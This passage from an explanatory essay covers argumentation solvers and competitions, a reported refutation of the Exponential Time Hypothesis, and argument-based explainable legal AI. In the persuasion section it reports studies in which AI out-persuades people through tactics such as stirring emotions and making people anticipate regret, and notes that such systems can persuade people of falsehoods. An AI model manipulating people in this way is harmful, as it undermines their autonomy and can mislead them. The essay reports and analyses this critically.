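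- not both diuretics and betablockers
- not both betablockers and emphysema
- not betablockers, since nothing attacks the emphysema argument and so nothing can defend betablockers against it

Four choices satisfy all three conditions, because the diuretics and emphysema arguments can each be in or out. These are the four admissible sets listed earlier. Translating is useful because researchers have spent decades making SAT solvers fast. For a question about every preferred extension, a solver that translates typically has to run the SAT solver on a series of formulas. The other kind, a direct solver, searches the graph with an algorithm written for the purpose.

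Two of the survey's authors, Matthias Thimm and Serena Villata, helped organise the first competition between solvers. *Summary Report of the First International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Thimm, Villata and colleagues, 2016) describes how it went. The sixth took place in 2025, and *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) gives its rules and most of its results.

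| | 2015 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvers | 18 | 18, counting variants of one solver once |
| Tasks | 16, from four questions under each of four semantics | 10 in the main track, with other tracks for approximate answers, changing graphs and assumption-based argumentation |
| Size of graphs | 141 to 9,473 arguments | at least 100 arguments (322 graphs) |
| Time limit per problem | 10 minutes | 20 minutes, or 1 minute for approximate answers |
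| Best solvers | CoQuiAAS, ArgSemSAT and LabSATSolver | mu-toksia and Fudge (four main tasks each), Scallop (two) |

The number of entrants hasn't grown, but by 2025 the organisers had dropped the grounded semantics and the task of listing every extension, and added a track in which the graph changes between questions. In 2015, eight of the 18 solvers used tailor-made algorithms and only five used SAT, yet the top three overall all translated the problems into SAT. The three solvers that won the main tasks in 2025 also rely on SAT solvers, according to ICCMA's *Results and Data*. All three took part in a new comparison, announced by Wallner (2026) in *ICCMA 2025*, in which every entrant had to use the same SAT solver.

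The two competitions used different graphs, so their results don't show how much faster solvers have become, but they do show that the worst case is a poor guide to what solvers can manage. On the question about every preferred extension, mu-toksia averaged 127 seconds per problem in 2025, with each failure counted as 2,400 seconds, so it failed on at most 17 of the 322 graphs.

Most of those graphs came from generators, and real applications may be easier. In the track for assumption-based argumentation, one set of problems came from a generator inspired by a real application. Apostolakis and colleagues describe this set as computationally simple for the competition's tasks, though it was originally meant for other tasks. The Weightmans program needed only the grounded semantics, and the framework of wild animal cases was small, so computing time was probably not what held these applications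 back. It could matter more if argument mining produces graphs from thousands of comments.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Atkinson and colleagues wrote that algorithms for NP-hard problems, those at least as hard as every problem in NP, usually need exponential time in the worst case. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed a precise version of this idea for 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

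AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on October 16 without human input, and the result also has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

The refutation is limited in scope. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm works for SAT when the length of each condition has a fixed limit. It gives nothing new for other famous NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

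Translating an argumentation problem into SAT produces longer conditions when arguments have more attackers. If no argument has more than some fixed number of attackers, the new result applies, and a program can decide in less than exponential time whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. The algorithm doesn't handle the extra "for every" in the question of whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension.

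Solvers won't get faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat CDCL, the search method behind practical SAT solvers.

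He also notes there that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, is still open. The completeness result for preferred extensions also still holds, because it concerns how hard the problem is compared with others in its class, which the refutation doesn't change.

### Machines that argue

Earlier debating software mostly organised what people said and added little or nothing of its own. Atkinson and colleagues wanted machines to take part in debates. Their main example was Arvina, a system that lets people and software agents debate on equal terms under the rules of a dialogue game. These rules, written in a specialised language, include whose turn it is, what each participant is committed to, and whether anyone may return to an earlier point. Arvina draws on the Argument Web, a public collection of analysed arguments that also records who made many of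 them. A software agent can therefore use one person's recorded arguments as its knowledge and present them in a new debate.

Arvina lets users explore arguments that people have already made on subjects such as climate change or abortion. It depends on the same slow analysis as argument mining did. In October 2017, Reed's centre tried a similar idea with the BBC, according to The Conversation. A tool called "debater" let listeners chair their own version of the radio programme *Moral Maze*, using the participants' arguments.

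Language models don't need a stock of recorded arguments to reply. Ajjour and colleagues had people rate counterarguments that four models wrote to posts from an online forum. Mistral-22b did best after training on the task, with counterarguments that averaged 3.5 out of 5 for how well they countered the post but only 2.7 for relevance. When trained only on other tasks, the same model averaged 2.8 and 2.2. These were fairly small models, so the ratings are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

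In the medium term, Atkinson and colleagues hoped for programs that would persuade people to make better choices, such as drinking less alcohol, not texting at the wheel, or revealing less personal information on social media. Such a program would have to find arguments that suit the person's knowledge, priorities and biases, which is a task for the rhetorical and dialogical layers. A project called Framework for Computational Persuasion was developing a model of argument for changing health behaviour.

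AI has since become very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They also tested 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI was also better at getting people to donate to charity.

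To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had been approached for donations to rate their conversation partner on seven possible mechanisms, including stirring emotions, building up commitment step by step, making people anticipate regret, and explaining what a donation would achieve. AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. None of these mechanisms requires a formal model of argument, and the advantage more likely comes from the language model's general ability to write and recall facts. The ratings don't rule out a formal model, however, because they don't measure how the system produced its words.

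The goal of building a machine that persuades has therefore been met, apparently without the layers that Atkinson and colleagues thought it would need. It is less clear that such machines help people make better choices, which was also their goal. A change in attitude during a conversation, or a single donation, is weak evidence that a program could get a patient to drink less for months. Such a program can also persuade people of something false, and the assessment layer was meant to guard against accepting bad arguments.

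For the longer term, Atkinson and colleagues imagined different kinds of robots surveying a large burning building. Each robot sees only its own surroundings, and the information they share is incomplete and inconsistent. One might report that a staircase is clear while another reports smoke on it, and the team would have to settle the conflict and perhaps change its plan. The robots might have nothing in common except the ability to argue, which Atkinson and colleagues called "a sort of universal social glue".

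They described no prototype. In the closest work that Ajjour and colleagues cite, several language models debate the same question, which in some experiments gave more accurate answers than a single model did. Those models all work from the same text and have no urgent deadline, whereas each robot would have to judge reports about places it can't see, and do so quickly because the fire is spreading.

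## Does argumentation make AI explainable and trustworthy?

Explainable AI refers to methods meant to let people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. Atkinson and colleagues used neither that term nor the word "trustworthy" in their 2017 survey, but referred to "robust intelligent systems". They came closest to discussing explainability when they remarked that evidence in court is a good test for models that combine numbers with arguments, because someone has to explain such evidence to people without statistical training.

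Atkinson had made the claim about explainability a few months earlier, in a March 2017 interview with the website Artificial Lawyer. A model of argument makes explicit why an argument is or is not acceptable, she said, so it suits applications "where explainability of outcomes is crucial". Her group's models had reproduced the courts' decisions in 100% of cases on ownership of wild animals, 96% on trade secrets and 90% on police searches of cars, though there were only 47 cases in total.

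Atkinson's co-author Serena Villata went further in *Artificial Argumentation for Humans* (2018). She started from public concern about AI's effects and the need for transparent machine deliberation, and called argumentation "a mandatory element". Her sentence is about machines that can use models of argument, so it is less bold than it sounds. In *Explanation in AI and law* (2020), Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala wrote that lay users need to be able to trust the decisions that AI tools recommend, and that legal AI had always treated explanation as central. They also identified gaps that future systems would have to fill before they could provide accurate, trustworthy and unbiased support.

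In her 2025 article for Science in Parliament, Atkinson wrote that a symbolic system, which works with explicit rules and arguments, can provide a legal justification for its conclusion and an explanation of why it didn't reach a different one. Because such systems are hard to scale, her group is researching ways to combine them with other kinds of AI. She treats explainability as necessary for trustworthy deployment, which is a weaker claim than saying that it makes a system trustworthy. After advising a government review of the criminal courts, she said that AI in the justice system must be "carefully designed, transparent and responsible", according to the University of Liverpool's *Sir Brian Leveson to speak on government criminal courts review* (2026).

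Put together, these statements suggest an argument in four steps:

1. The program computes its conclusion from explicit arguments.
2. Those arguments use terms that the user understands.
3. So the user can check the conclusion.
4. So the user can have good reason to trust the program.

The fourth step requires warranted trust, and trust is warranted only if it rises and falls with the program's reliability. A user's confidence is not enough, because a fluent explanation can raise it even when the answer is wrong.

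### A program for fair-trial cases

The best test of this argument is a program that Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon built for the European Court of Human Rights (*Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, 2023). The Court hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. The program deals with Article 6, the right to a fair trial.

Like the Weightmans program, it is an abstract dialectical framework. Each statement's acceptance condition is a function that computes the statement's value from the values of the statements linked to it from below. Dung's frameworks are a special case in which you always accept an argument if and only if you accept none of its attackers. In the hypertension example, the condition for betablockers would be "not diuretics and not emphysema". An abstract dialectical framework also allows conditions such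 as "A or B" or "at least two of these five", and in one version the values can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the Article 6 model, the verdict is at the top of a tree and 35 questions are at the bottom. To find no violation, the program has to accept five issues: the applicant is a victim, the application is admissible, the case was fair and public, the national court presumed the applicant innocent, and the applicant had the minimum rights of a defendant. "Fair and public" in turn has six conditions, one of which is that the case took a reasonable time. That condition depends on two of the questions:

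- Did the case take a reasonable time?
- Did the government avoid causing unreasonable delays?

If both answers are yes, the program accepts "reasonable time". If the government caused unreasonable delays, the program rejects "reasonable time", then "fair and public", and reports a violation, even if every other answer favours the state.

The program made its only error on this branch. In Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina, the Court found a violation but the program did not, because Collenette and colleagues had entered the answer that the government caused no unreasonable delay. Removing that one answer corrects the verdict. They could find the mistake because the program shows every step, an advantage over a program that gives only a verdict.

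The mistake may simply come from the wording of the second question. It is printed in the published list as "Did the government cause any unreasonable delays?", but entering that factor tells the program that there were none. Anyone who answered yes and entered the factor would have produced this error. Collenette and colleagues instead point to the difficulty of the case.

### What the 97% measures

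Collenette and colleagues report that the program agreed with the Court in 97% of 40 cases. Ten of these had already been used to test an earlier version of the model. The other 30 were new, and the program got 29 of them right (14 of 15 violations and all 15 non-violations). One case, Khanustaranov v. Russia, appears in both groups, but counting it once still gives 97%. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 30 new ones is wide, from about 83% to almost 100%.

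The bigger problem is that Collenette and colleagues entered the answers by hand from the Court's published judgments, and they describe no step to hide the outcome from whoever did so. Many of the questions also ask for a legal conclusion, such as whether there was "equality of arms" (a fair balance between the two sides), and a person who has read the judgment already knows what the Court concluded. The 97% therefore shows that the tree represents the law well and that its makers can usually read a judgment correctly, but not that the program can predict what the Court will decide.

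Collenette and colleagues compare their result with a machine-learning program by Nikolaos Aletras and others, which was right in 79% of 584 cases, and in 84% of the 80 that concerned Article 6. Other such programs typically score 70 to 85%. The comparison is uneven, because the machine-learning programs have to find what matters in a text, while the Liverpool program gets the answers from a person. Collenette and colleagues rightly object that machine-learning studies take the facts from judgments, which judges write afterwards to justify their decision, but the same objection applies to their own test.

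They reply that someone always has to write down the facts, so answering the questions takes no more work. That is a fair point about effort, but writing down what happened at a trial is different from deciding whether the trial was fair.

Machine learning does look worse on new cases. JURI Says, a program that predicts the Court's decisions before they appear, had been right only 59.1% of the time by mid-2022. Collenette and colleagues didn't test their program on undecided cases, so their study doesn't show which would do better.

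A fairer comparison would have a machine answer the questions. In the first attempt at such a hybrid, a logical model was over 90% accurate when people assigned the factors and below 70% when a program did. Mumford and co-authors note that language technology has improved greatly since then, but a hybrid needs examples that show which factors apply. No such examples existed for this court, so they had to organise the labelling themselves. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon then trained models on labels of this kind in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (2023).

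In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that an explanation must also cover why a factor applies to the case. Existing explanations leave this out, so a user can check how the program got from "the government caused no delay" to "no violation", but not why anyone thought there was no delay. The third step of the argument therefore holds for only part of the reasoning, and in many cases probably the less disputed part.

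The second step depends on who the user is. Atkinson, Collenette and colleagues say in *From Formal Models to Practical Tools* that often only people familiar with how the law works in practice can supply the information such a system needs. An applicant would hardly use a term like "equality of arms", though a lawyer would.

### Fourteen lawyers

Collenette and colleagues also asked lawyers about a different program, which advises whether an application is admissible. This is useful because the Court rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible. After a pilot with three lawyers, 14 lawyers who work with the Court tried a web version and filled in a questionnaire. Most said that the explanations justified the program's recommendations and were easy to read. Almost all found the program useful, and most expected it to save them time. One asked for references to the key cases behind each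 reason.

Miller (2017) complained in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation, so asking users was better than usual practice. But the lawyers weren't asked whether they trusted the program, and the study didn't test whether they would notice a wrong recommendation or measure how often the admissibility program is right. The 97% figure is for a different program from the one that was praised, and neither result shows that trust in either program would be warranted. The CAPSULE trial is also a cause for caution, because many of its doctors never opened the reasons.

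Making an explanation complete can also make it harder to read. The fair-trial program's explanation of a sample case runs to nearly fifty statements. Collenette and colleagues thought this too much for a lay user, so the admissibility program shows only the branch that led it to advise against applying. But the long version lets a careful reader catch mistakes. In one line the applicant "suffered no disadvantage", and in the next the case is therefore admissible, although the model requires a disadvantage.

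The available alternatives can be much worse. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a language model to predict whether the same court would find a violation, and used two techniques to pick out the fragments of text behind each prediction. They measured the fragments' faithfulness to the model by how well its confidence held up with only the fragments as input, and how far it fell when they were removed. The better technique scored 0.61 and 0.78, against 0.25 and 0.45 for random fragments.

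A legal expert then read the fragments from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. In seven of them, the better technique's fragments neither supported that finding nor were enough to reach it. The same was true of nine cases for the other technique. Many fragments were scraps such as "stated that, based". The test used only one expert and ten cases, and neither technique involves argumentation. Still, the result supports Atkinson's complaint that machine learning can't give explanations in legal terms, and it shows that an explanation can score well for faithfulness and be useless to a lawyer.

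Namazov and colleagues also found serious errors in earlier data. In one dataset from 2019, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were actually non-violations. One of the studies behind the 70 to 85% range used this dataset, so that range is doubtful.

### Arguments written by a language model

If experts have to supply the knowledge, the method stays expensive. A language model can write the arguments instead. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a system that judges whether a claim is true:

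1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. A deeper version adds an argument for and against each of these.
2. The model scores each argument from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a strength for the claim, which counts as true if the result is above 0.5.

The formula starts from a base score b for the claim itself. Let s be the strength of the support and a the strength of the attack. If s is larger, the claim's final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a). If a is larger, the final strength is b − b(a − s). If s and a are equal, the final strength is b.

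One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the result would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. Freedman and colleagues report 0.75, which implies a base score of about 0.7. So the model's own score for the claim was already well above the threshold, and the arguments only raised it a little. (When asked outright, the same model called the claim false.)

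Freedman and colleagues tested the system with seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They also tested it with an eighth model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. The averages below come from their published results for all 22 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o on medical claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67% | 85% |
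| Ask for a confidence score | 66% | 82% |
| Ask for reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought) | 69% | 85% |
| Two arguments, neutral base score | 61% | 74% |
| Two arguments, base score from the model | 67% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with chain-of-thought, which is about right for the last row of the table. But accuracy is the lowest in the table when the arguments alone decide, and letting the model score the claim first only raises it to roughly what a confidence score achieves without arguments. The arguments seem to add little to accuracy, at least with these models, which are now old.

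The arguments and scores would still be worth having if they explained the verdict. Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the arguments, the scores and the formula fully determine the result. This is true of the third stage, where the formula is applied and anyone can redo the arithmetic. It isn't true of the first two, because the graph doesn't show why the network wrote one argument rather than another, or scored it 0.85 rather than 0.6. They criticise chain-of-thought because the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the same criticism applies to their own arguments and scores.

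So the explanation accurately describes the calculation, but not necessarily what the network did. The fair-trial program also leaves the answers at the bottom of its tree unexplained, but a person gave those answers and can defend them. A language model can produce a defence when asked, but that defence may not describe what the network did either.

### Contesting a decision

A better case for these systems may be that people can correct them. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly judged a claim false. A user noticed a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowered that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes an interactive system in which users' changes revise the verdict.

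Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one there, can't lower the claim's strength, and that doing the same on the other side can't raise it. An ordinary chatbot offers no such guarantee, since its reply to an objection is unpredictable. However, the proof allows for changes that have no effect, which a different formula rules out. The guarantee also holds whether or not the objection is correct, so a bad objection moves the verdict as reliably as a good one.

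Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that AI systems need computational argumentation to be contestable. European data protection law already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but most explainable AI offers only an explanation. They say that a contestable system needs an explanation, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and a way for the system to correct the problem.

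"Towards Artificial Argumentation" gives the example of a bank whose rules limit loans to people in continuous employment and count a career break as an interruption. From a common kind of explanation, a rejected applicant would learn that career breaks counted against them. An applicant who can see the rules, and whose break was parental leave, can object that the rules are biased against parents. The bank can then add an exception, which also helps the next applicant.

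This seems right about what a fair system needs, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the system beforehand. But such a system may not need argumentation. In the loan example, most of the benefit comes from readable rules, which a bank could publish and amend without a graph of attacks. Argumentation is more useful when someone answers an objection with another objection, for example if the bank replies that the applicant's leave ended two years before they returned to work.

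*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining these ideas. A language model would write the arguments, each with a pointer to its source text, and a solver would determine which to accept. If a doctor added that the patient has a contraindication, the solver would recompute the result and might withdraw the prescription, much as the emphysema argument does in the survey's example. The pointers would help with the gap at the bottom of the tree, because a user could at least check an argument against its source, even without knowing why the network wrote it.

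Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits are unproven. They ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, whether people and AI together make fewer errors than either separately, and how easily people can find the mistakes. They also cite research in which the format of an explanation affected how much patients and doctors trusted it. If format alone can change trust, an evaluation has to record how often people accept wrong advice, as well as how much they like the explanation.
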